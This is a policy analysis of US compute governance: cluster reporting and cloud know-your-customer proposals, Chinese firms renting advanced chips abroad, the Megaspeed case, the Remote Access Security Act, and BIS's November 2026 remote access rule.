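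But 300 Gbit/s is slow for a link between two large sites. Sending the 2 terabytes of updates from one step of training a trillion-parameter model would take 53 seconds, several times as long as the step might take. If BIS had applied the condition to links between sites, it would have counted some sites as one cluster even though they could not efficiently train a model together. A cloud company with fast fibre between all its data centres might have had to report them as a single cluster. But the draft refers to "data center networking", which BIS could have read as excluding long-distance links. In that case, the company with two sites of 30,000 chips would again not have had to report them.

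### Foreign customers of US clouds

The cloud proposal came out earlier, in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) applied to infrastructure as a service, meaning rented servers on which customers run their own software. It combined instructions from two presidents. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, Trump had signed Executive Order 13984 to counter foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. The order called for rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order extended these instructions to cover AI training and resellers.

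Under the proposal, a US provider would have had to identify every foreign customer, however small. It would also have had to report to the Commerce Department any transaction that it knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The wording "could allow" matters because a provider can know what a customer's chips can do without knowing what the customer does with them.

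Under the provisional test in Biden's order, such a model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the reporting duty's definition. A foreign customer who used that many operations on 40,000 H100s over a little more than ten weeks would not have met the test, because the cluster was too small. This is a strange result for a duty concerned with the model, and the Commerce Department could have changed it when it set its own criteria.

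Foreign resellers, which open an account with a US provider and sell the capacity on, would have had to check their own customers to similar standards and report large training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports to the government. The provider would have had to bar resellers that refused to comply from selling its services. The order called for resellers to keep each customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and the internet addresses the customer connected from. These requirements would have extended the rule beyond the provider's direct customers, although the provider would have depended on the reseller's honesty.

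In 2021 the department had asked for comments on the customer checks and received 21. Providers normally collected an email address and a payment method, but little else was common to all of them. Most commenters warned about the cost. Some thought that competent hackers would get past any identity check, and some expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. The department responded by letting providers adapt their checks to their size and risk, and by offering exemptions to those with good abuse-prevention programmes.

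The proposal did not cover American customers, so SpaceX, for example, would not have had to identify or report Anthropic. The September draft counted any company organised under US law as a US person, whoever owned it. With the same definition in the cloud rule, a foreign developer could have rented chips through an American subsidiary without counting as a foreign customer.

### A check on the largest customers

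A narrower scheme was already under discussion when Biden signed his order. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checks on both domestic and foreign customers, but only those using enough computing to train one of the most advanced models. They suggested an initial threshold of about the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so customers above the threshold could afford the cost of complying with the checks.

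The provider would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors, and identify everyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and look into any company that sublet chips from the customer. It would report customers that matched a government profile of high risk, such as those with strong links to a country of concern or unexplained funding. The scheme could also enforce other rules, such as the export controls Egan and Heim wanted, which would bar large-scale cloud access for companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

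Since a provider bills by the chip-hour, it can keep a running total of each customer's computing. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, with the provider cutting off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a customer using 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would trigger the warnings after about 14 and 23 days and reach the threshold after 29. The six days between the second warning and the threshold may be enough to finish a check already under way. A customer using all of Colossus 2 would cover that interval in only about nine hours, so for the largest sites the provider has to do the checks before the customer gets access. That should be feasible, because renting such a site takes months of negotiation.

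Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold. This depends on where the government sets the threshold and how often it revises it. They expected more customers to cross a fixed threshold as training runs grew, but better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also criticised the use of computing thresholds in the September draft.

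Banks have had similar duties for decades, with mixed results. According to Egan and Heim, banks largely ignored the reporting requirements of the US Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Checks on a few dozen buyers of AI computing would cost far less, but the government would still need staff who could tell when a provider was not doing them properly.

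### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues' later paper goes beyond identity checks and gives providers four roles. The order and the January 2024 cloud proposal covered only parts of these roles.

| Role | What the provider would do | What the order and the cloud proposal included |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect customers' models and data from theft | No new duty for providers; developers had to report their own precautions |
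| Record keeping | Keep customers' identities and computing use on file | Foreign customers |
| Verification | Check identities and compare customers' statements with their actual use | Identities of foreign customers |
| Enforcement | Refuse or withdraw access | On government instructions, against foreign users or countries linked to cyberattacks |

The biggest addition to Biden's order is verification. The order relied on American developers to report their own training runs and didn't assign anyone to check the reports. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips and declares that it is training five small models, each below the threshold. If the chips exchange data in five separate groups, the provider has some evidence for the declaration, but if they all exchange data with one another at every training step, it has reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

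The order also left a gap in enforcement. The government could have told a provider to close the account of a foreign customer with a record of cyberattacks. It had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later, or to stop an American customer for either reason. Providers can easily suspend an account, so the obstacle was legal. Blocking one model while leaving the rest of the account open is harder because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data.

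Security is the role providers already fill best, at least against ordinary thieves. Heim and colleagues judged that the usual protections were almost certainly too weak against hackers working for a government, who are the most likely to want a stolen model.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Cloud contracts generally forbid providers from looking at a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers of different sizes in late 2023 and early 2024, and found that the providers often already used hardware measurements to understand customers' work and improve their own services.

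| What the provider sees | What it suggests about the type of work | What it says about the size |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and network booked | Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network make large-scale training more likely | Maximum operations per second |
| Hours in use | Little by itself | Together with the chips booked, an upper limit on total operations |
| Traffic between machines | Regular patterns suggest that the chips are training one model | Which machines are working on the same job |
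| Traffic to the outside | Low during training, higher when a model serves users | Whether machines elsewhere may be taking part |
| Power consumption | Steady in training, more variable when a model serves users | A rough estimate, since power does not rise in proportion to work done |

Two customers could each rent 30,000 H100s for 60 days and receive identical bills, which alone would give the same upper limit on the operations each performed. The first customer's chips draw nearly constant power, exchange data in a regular rhythm and send little to the internet. This customer is probably training a model, and at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision the total would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The second customer's chips are busier in the daytime than at night, and constantly receive requests and send answers. This customer is probably running a chatbot, and those operations would not count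 towards a training threshold.

Counters on the chips make the estimate of size more precise. They can also record the number format, which helps distinguish AI from scientific simulations that need higher-precision numbers. These counters are harder for the provider to read when a customer rents "bare metal", meaning machines without the provider's management software, but the provider still controls the network and can measure traffic and power use.

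In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, a classifier used such data to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Researchers who collect this kind of data mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low if large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 big jobs, ten of which are training runs it should report, and its software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. The software would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be false. Reporting every flag to the government would seriously harm innocent customers and waste the regulator's time.

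Heim and colleagues therefore want the software to be one step in a longer process. The provider would first list the hardware configurations large enough to train an advanced model, which excludes nearly all its customers. It would identify the remaining customers and ask them to declare what they were doing. The software would then compare each declaration with the measurements, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. With perhaps 20 customers left after the first step, a few false alarms are manageable.

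The patterns will also change. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so a training run can spend much of its time doing what looks like serving users. The September 2024 draft would have counted all of this as training, because its definition covered any process in which a model uses computing power to learn from data. A provider that recognised only the older, steadier pattern would underestimate how much training its customers did. Some customers may also disguise their work. Heim and colleagues argue that disguises usually make the chips less efficient, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars, but this would not deter a government that cared more about secrecy than cost.

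### Limits of supervision by providers

Checks by a provider are weakest when the provider trains the model itself, as Google and Meta do. They are also weaker when the provider owns a large stake in its customer, because it then benefits from the customer's success. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections by the regulator, a whistleblower scheme, and possibly licences for providers. A register of chip sales would also help, because the government could compare the chips a company had bought with the clusters it had reported. These measures are reasonable, but they require the government to do much of the work it meant to delegate to providers.

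The Colossus 1 lease adds a problem that the paper does not discuss. SpaceX and Anthropic are competitors, so SpaceX has little reason to cover up for its tenant. But SpaceX could learn from detailed measurements of Anthropic's chips how Anthropic trains and runs its models. Such a tenant would want the data to go straight to a regulator, or the provider's staff to see only totals.

A customer that divides its work among several providers can stay below the threshold at each of them. Heim and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical if the threshold is slightly above the size of current models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough spare chips. This argument is persuasive for a model that far exceeds the threshold, but not for one only slightly above it. Heim and colleagues also want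 providers to record a customer's rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer computing as fast as a very large training run would deserves attention even if the customer leaves early.

Providers could also share information about their customers. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict this because the providers are competitors. They recommend official guidance, and note that US authorities have accepted the sharing of information on cyber threats. Cryptographic methods would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This works only if both providers know who the customer really is.

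Resellers cause problems for the same reason. The owner of the chips can measure the work but can't identify the developer, while the last reseller in the chain knows who the developer is but may not have access to the measurements. The January 2024 proposal would have sent reports about foreign customers up this chain. For American customers, each contract would have to include a similar duty.

The privacy objection is stronger when a scheme covers more people. Egan and Heim's scheme would affect a small number of companies, and European data protection law mainly protects individuals. The January proposal would have covered every foreign customer of a US cloud, including a student renting one server. European courts have twice struck down agreements on data transfers to the United States, so European customers might well have challenged it. As a compromise, Heim and colleagues suggest that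 providers report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

Technology may eventually reduce the conflict between privacy and verification. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area whose contents the provider cannot read. With suitable software, a customer could use this area to prove a single fact, such as which safety test it had run, without revealing its model or data. Nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

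Customers who dislike the rules can also switch to foreign cloud providers. The January proposal applied to American providers and resellers of their services, but a foreign company that had bought its own Nvidia chips would have had no duties under it. Stricter checks in the United States would have made such companies more attractive. Both papers therefore call for international standards, with access to advanced chips as an incentive for countries to join.

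### What remains after the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Two months earlier, the AI policy database AGORA still listed the cluster reporting rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and BIS does not appear to have completed the rule since. The draft relied on both Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the act in place, so a later president could give a similar instruction.

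The cloud proposal does not appear to have become a final rule either, but more of its legal basis survived. The duty to identify foreign customers and the power to restrict their accounts come from Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation of Biden's order did not affect. The 2021 order rests on a national emergency declared in 2015, and in June 2025 Trump amended the order declaring that emergency but did not end the emergency, according to the Federal Register (2025). The reports on foreign training runs and the checks by foreign resellers lost their legal basis because they came from Biden's order.

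If the Commerce Department finished the surviving part of the rule, American cloud providers would have to identify their foreign customers but not report the models those customers trained. A foreign reseller would be the customer of record, and the rule would not require it to identify the companies using the chips. BIS has since taken up checks on cloud customers separately, under export control law, through the due diligence provisions of its November 2026 remote access rule.

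## Renting abroad the chips that cannot be bought

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the rule would not have stopped those customers from renting chips. BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but export law still let a Chinese company use those chips in Malaysia, Japan or even the United States, as long as somebody else owned them. Several of China's largest AI developers were doing so by the time BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026.

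### Why renting did not count as exporting

The Export Administration Regulations apply when somebody sends hardware, software or technical information out of the United States or from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the rules also covered computing power sold over a network. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion the following January that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

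A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and if the customer sent the results of its work abroad, the provider was not their exporter. A provider that sent a customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual would still be exporting it. Americans also needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and being aware of a high probability counted as knowing. But the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, and a provider in that position will rarely know enough to need a licence.

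Part of BIS's reasoning fits today's AI clusters badly. An existing licence exception let companies ship certain computers abroad if nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, had no access to them in person or over a network. The "no access" condition on supercomputers in the 1980s was much the same. BIS decided that the exception's condition did not apply to a cloud in which a job might run on any of many machines, because nobody could tell which ones a customer was using. But when a developer leases a fixed block of chips for several years, the operator knows which machines the developer is using.

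The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the argument to software, concluding that a foreign customer who runs a program on an American server without downloading it has not received an export. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that these opinions dealt with particular facts and that BIS never intended them as a full set of rules for cloud computing.

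### How ByteDance could use chips in Malaysia

The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* summarises a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on the largest rental with a published chip count. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Blackwell-generation model that no company may export to China. The arrangement works in five steps.

1. Investors outside China set up a cloud company. Aolani Cloud dates from late 2023, has a Singapore venture capital firm among its backers and a holding company in the Cayman Islands. ByteDance could not simply have used a Malaysian subsidiary as the buyer, because since late 2023 US rules have required a licence for sales to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they take delivery.
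2. The cloud company buys the servers. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, supplies them to Aolani in Malaysia, a country under no US arms embargo.
3. Aolani installs the servers, keeps title to them and runs them. Malaysia has required a permit for moving such chips out of the country since July 2025.
4. ByteDance rents the chips, and its engineers send programs and data over the network. The chips stay where they are, so by the reasoning of the 2009 opinion nobody has exported anything to China.
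5. ByteDance trains a model and copies it to its own servers.

The arrangement would become illegal if Aolani shipped the chips to China without a licence. The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken from data centres in Southeast Asia. ByteDance's arrangement lets it use the same kind of chip without smuggling. An Nvidia spokesman said the export rules, by design, "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries".

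The US government had ways to intervene. In 2024 it made the Emirati company G42 choose between Nvidia's chips and its investments in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, and G42 gave up the investments. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), BIS could also have attached conditions on remote use to chip export licences, but historically had not done so. The government had fewer options inside the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

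### Rentals on record

The table lists the overseas deals for which press reports give a number of chips. The last column applies the formula for training compute, assuming that a B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second and that all the chips work on one model at 40% utilisation.

| Tenant | Owner or operator | Location | Chips | Status when reported | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
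|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud (both) | Malaysia | about 36,000 B200 | Planned, March 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | Japan | 15,000 B200 | $1.2 billion deal, December 2025 | 12 weeks |
| ByteDance | Not named | Indonesia | over 7,000 B200 | In talks, March 2026 | 26 weeks |
| INF Tech | Not named | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell | In use, November 2025 | 80 weeks |

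INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that works on financial and scientific AI. Tan argues that it had enough chips to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. Tan is right about the most advanced models, but in about eight weeks INF Tech could still have passed 10^25 FLOP, the lower of the two thresholds that lawmakers have used.

Other rentals are less well documented. TechSpot relays a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, on chips leased from non-Chinese operators. The shift offshore sped up after April 2025, when Washington increased demand for rentals by restricting sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. ByteDance also rented chips inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* cites a 2024 report by The Information that Oracle was the provider,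 and in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of both Oracle and Google.

Knowing who owns the chips does not always reveal who is paying for them. Aolani had about $100 million in hardware before the ByteDance deal, according to Reuters, and the new cluster would cost over $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear who is funding the expansion. Aolani said its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them.

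Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, minus sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the capacity that American AI labs use. It therefore includes all the chips that Chinese companies could conceivably have rented, even those that other customers were using. The lower figure comes from press reports of actual rentals, and King thinks the true total is probably close to it. The four deals in the table make up about a fifth of the lower figure, even counting the one still in talks.

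King estimates that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. That percentage depends on how much computing China already has. Its official capacity in September 2026 was 2,592 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s if the government counts 16-bit operations at peak speed, which would make the increase about 25%. But the official total includes many chips that are idle or hard to use, and the rented ones are among the best available, so King's 60% may better reflect what China's leading developers gain.

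### Megaspeed: what is suspected and what is known

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has been under US investigation since 2024. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Alice Huang, later its chief executive, controlled it until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. US and Singapore officials inspected Megaspeed's Singapore operation and interviewed Huang in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. This chronology comes from AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

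On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them US goods. The six include Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and Apex were or would become involved in diverting chips. It can list a company because of such a risk, without proving that the company broke the law.

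Press coverage often runs together two different suspicions, that Megaspeed diverted chips to China and that it rented them to Chinese companies.

| Claim | Would it break the law? | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips went from Megaspeed to China | Yes, without a US licence | US investigation since 2024; no finding of a violation |
| False declarations accompanied purchases of servers | Yes, in Singapore | Singapore investigation since February 2025, still open |
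| Megaspeed rented capacity to Alibaba's subsidiary | Not in itself, before the November 2026 rule | An unnamed source described the payment; company filings show a related claim on assets |

Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count could show whether chips are missing, but not who used the ones that are present. US authorities also suspect Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore has investigated her over the declarations, not for espionage. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips, which denies the first claim but not the third.

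The rental's unusual terms matter for any rule based on ownership. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia, and took a claim on some of their assets as security. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. The unnamed source told Reuters that such prepayments are common between data centre companies and their customers. But a tenant has some of the powers of an owner if it has paid for the chips in advance and might take over the owner's business in a default, even though a register would still list Speedmatrix as the owner. If Apex enforced its claim, the chips could pass to a Chinese-owned company without being moved.

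### Rationing chips by country

The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The closest US allies, in Tier 1, could buy freely, while China and other embargoed countries were in Tier 3. Everyone else was in Tier 2, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it. Each Tier 2 country could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s rated at about 15,800 each. A country that adopted matching export controls could import up to twice as much.

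Malaysia was in Tier 2. A B200 has a rating of about 36,000, so the 36,000 chips for ByteDance would have had a combined rating of 1.3 billion, more than one and a half times Malaysia's basic allowance for all three years. Aolani would have needed special authorisation to build the cluster, unless Malaysia had qualified for the higher limit and nobody else had imported much.

The rule's second criterion was the buyer's headquarters. Cloud companies from the United States or other Tier 1 countries could apply for a general authorisation and then build in Tier 2 countries outside the cap. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the rule to shift chips to the large American clouds without necessarily reducing the total. That would have helped US authorities, since they have more influence over Microsoft or Oracle than over a company in the Cayman Islands. But a provider's headquarters doesn't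 determine who rents its chips, and ByteDance was already a customer of American clouds. The rule also restricted Chinese access through the cloud, but SemiAnalysis saw a large loophole in those restrictions.

The Trump administration announced before the rule took effect that it would rescind and replace it, and never enforced it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives has twice passed a bill to change the definition that caused the problem. It passed the first Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler introduced a new version in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

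The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines this as a foreign person accessing an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection from somewhere other than where the item is. The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", and the Commerce Secretary must determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to write rules on which items, customers and uses needed a licence, since the bill would not ban any rental, and it would have to keep two congressional committees informed.

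Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower version in December 2025.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| To what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which names sensitive goods and technologies |
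| By what means | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |

During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill covered foreign persons of concern from the countries listed in the Senate version. The House text contains no such list, so a German university renting American chips would fall within the House definition if the Commerce Secretary found a serious risk, but it would fall outside the Senate's.

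The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objects to the last row of the Senate column. Infrastructure as a service covers only the rented servers. In platform as a service, the provider also supplies the software environment, and the customer might upload its data and start a training run without managing any machines. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that a developer could train the same model either way, but the Senate bill would cover only infrastructure as a service. It recommends adding platforms, including any managed service on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could take a rental outside the law by adding software.

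IAPS is more cautious about software as a service, in which the customer uses a finished program such as a chatbot. The House definition appears to include it, which would give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models as well as chips. The Commerce Department had already told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. The department relied on controls on military intelligence, and IAPS found it unclear whether those controls covered people who used the models remotely without receiving a copy. Congress could settle that question too, but the bill would then extend beyond chip rental to the sale of AI.

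Both versions depend on someone identifying the customer. Tan lists ways to evade such checks, including shell companies, connections that disguise the user's location, and training runs split between data centres. The Senate bill was still before the banking committee when IAPS published its recommendations, some time after May 2026. It does not appear to have become law since.

### Voluntary reports by cloud companies

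In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a much smaller step. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said the bill would give American companies the "legal clarity" to do so.

Legal clarity would help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears a lawsuit, but it would not give a reluctant provider a reason to report a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Banks largely ignored even a mandatory reporting duty until the penalties became serious. Providers also had little to report while the rentals were lawful, since ByteDance training a chatbot on Oracle's chips was not misuse under any rule. The lawmakers were mainly concerned with American providers, but most of the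 known large rentals were from foreign ones.

### Whether to close the gap

Supporters of a ban think renting should be treated the same as buying. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". For training a model, a rented chip is as good as one in the developer's own building. Tan adds that renting weakens American leverage over China. The US has used export licences in negotiations, for example over rare earth minerals, and a licence to buy chips is worth less to China if its companies can rent better ones. Supporters also fear that Chinese developers will use American hardware to catch up with American developers and take their customers.

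Heim and Egan (2023), who had proposed checks on the largest customers, made the best case for allowing rentals. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, they told BIS that controls on physical chips are blunt because the government can rarely see or change what happens to a chip after its sale. A rented chip stays with the provider, which already measures each customer's use for billing and can end access at any time. They recommended refusing large-scale access to companies on the Entity List, monitoring how much each country rented, and extending the restrictions if new models proved dangerous. They argued that a blanket ban would cost American providers business and encourage China to develop its own chips.

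This argument is sound for an American provider with customer checks in place, but much weaker for the rentals that took place in Southeast Asia. The US government received no usage data from Aolani, and after two years of investigating Megaspeed it had published no finding on where the chips were. It could stop new deliveries to Megaspeed but could not turn off the machines already installed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that Washington cannot know how China uses rented computing without customer checks or something similar. King's upper estimate is 13 times her lower one, which supports that conclusion.

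Cutting off a customer also works only before the training run ends. A customer renting ByteDance's planned cluster could pass 10^26 FLOP in five weeks and keep the finished model even if it then lost its lease. A policy that relied on the Entity List would also miss companies that the government leaves off it for diplomatic reasons. AsiaOne's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Washington had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

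The commercial argument is stronger. Nvidia argues that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep using them, and a country whose data centres lose their Chinese tenants may look for other chip suppliers. Malaysia could not easily switch now, because Chinese chip makers have few AI chips to export, but it might do so over the five to seven years that many of these leases run.

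Tan also warns that China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare-earth exports after the US extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Another objection is that the US can use this measure only once and should save it until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. Waiting also has a drawback, because each model trained in the meantime remains in use after the US acts.

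Tan thinks Congress should address domestic and overseas rentals together, since tenants shut out of Malaysia might otherwise move to American data centres. For Heim and Egan, that could be an improvement. US intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreign customers from American cloud companies, and a court order or a new rule would reach the machines directly. Tan suspects this is why Chinese developers have preferred to rent elsewhere.

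## The US remote access rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on overseas chip rental, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, which means it applies before the public has commented on it. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order on terminology, BIS writes "super intelligence" where its earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

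The rule has two main parts. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips in any foreign data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, though there is an exception for American firms. The data centre requirement is more unusual because a change of user alone can make it apply to chips installed years ago.

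### A licence for the chips, depending on the customer

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's 2009 opinion without entirely overturning it. Selling computing time is still not an export in itself, but the chips that supply it are under an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on what somebody will do with them. BIS chose this over the more direct method of declaring that renting out a chip over a network is an export.

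Anyone who exports advanced chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, directly or indirectly, to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Country Group D:5 has more than 20 members, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), but the known large rentals all involve Chinese companies. The data centre can be in any foreign country, so the rule covers Tencent's chips in Japan as well as ByteDance's in Malaysia.

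An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. All four overseas rentals with published chip counts are far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance are more than 100 times the threshold. The threshold for reporting clusters under President Biden's 2023 order was about 67 times as high, if both are measured in 8-bit operations.

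A customer with 760 H100s could not train one of the most advanced models. At 40% utilisation, it would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. But it could run 47 copies of such a model if each copy needed 16 chips, and each copy could answer many users at once. BIS gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule, and the low threshold makes more sense as a control on running them.

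The threshold depends on capacity, regardless of how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one week would exceed it but could perform only about 2.4 × 10^23 operations in that time. A company that kept 700 H100s for two years would stay below it and could perform about 1.8 × 10^25, over 70 times as many. Few developers would want to train a model that slowly, but a company could use the same chips to adapt and run models that others had trained.

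The rule also leaves unclear how to count several customers at the same site. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one sentence to providing computing power to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese firms rent 300 H100s each, each firm is well below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The word "aggregate" suggests adding their chips together, and a cautious provider will do so.

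A supplier may need a licence for more chips than the Chinese customer uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the control as covering chips for use in a data centre that provides computing power above the threshold to such companies. Suppose a site already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer and then orders 500 more for a Dutch bank. On that wording, the supplier would need a licence for the bank's chips too, because they are going to the same data centre.

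US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if American parts account for only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster reports that this exemption is not available under the BIS rule, so an American chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own server.

### What providers must know about their customers

The words "direct or indirect" are meant to cover resale. If a data centre in Thailand rents 2,000 H100s to a Singapore cloud company, which rents them to a developer in Shanghai, the data centre is indirectly providing computing power to the developer, and its contract with the Singapore company does not exempt it. The rule also covers computing power provided "for" a Chinese company, which seems to include work done on the company's behalf without its engineers logging in, such as running its chatbot for users in Southeast Asia.

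But the Thai data centre needs a licence only if it knows about the developer, or knows it very probably has such a customer. BIS also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anybody in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country owns or controls the customer, even through other companies.

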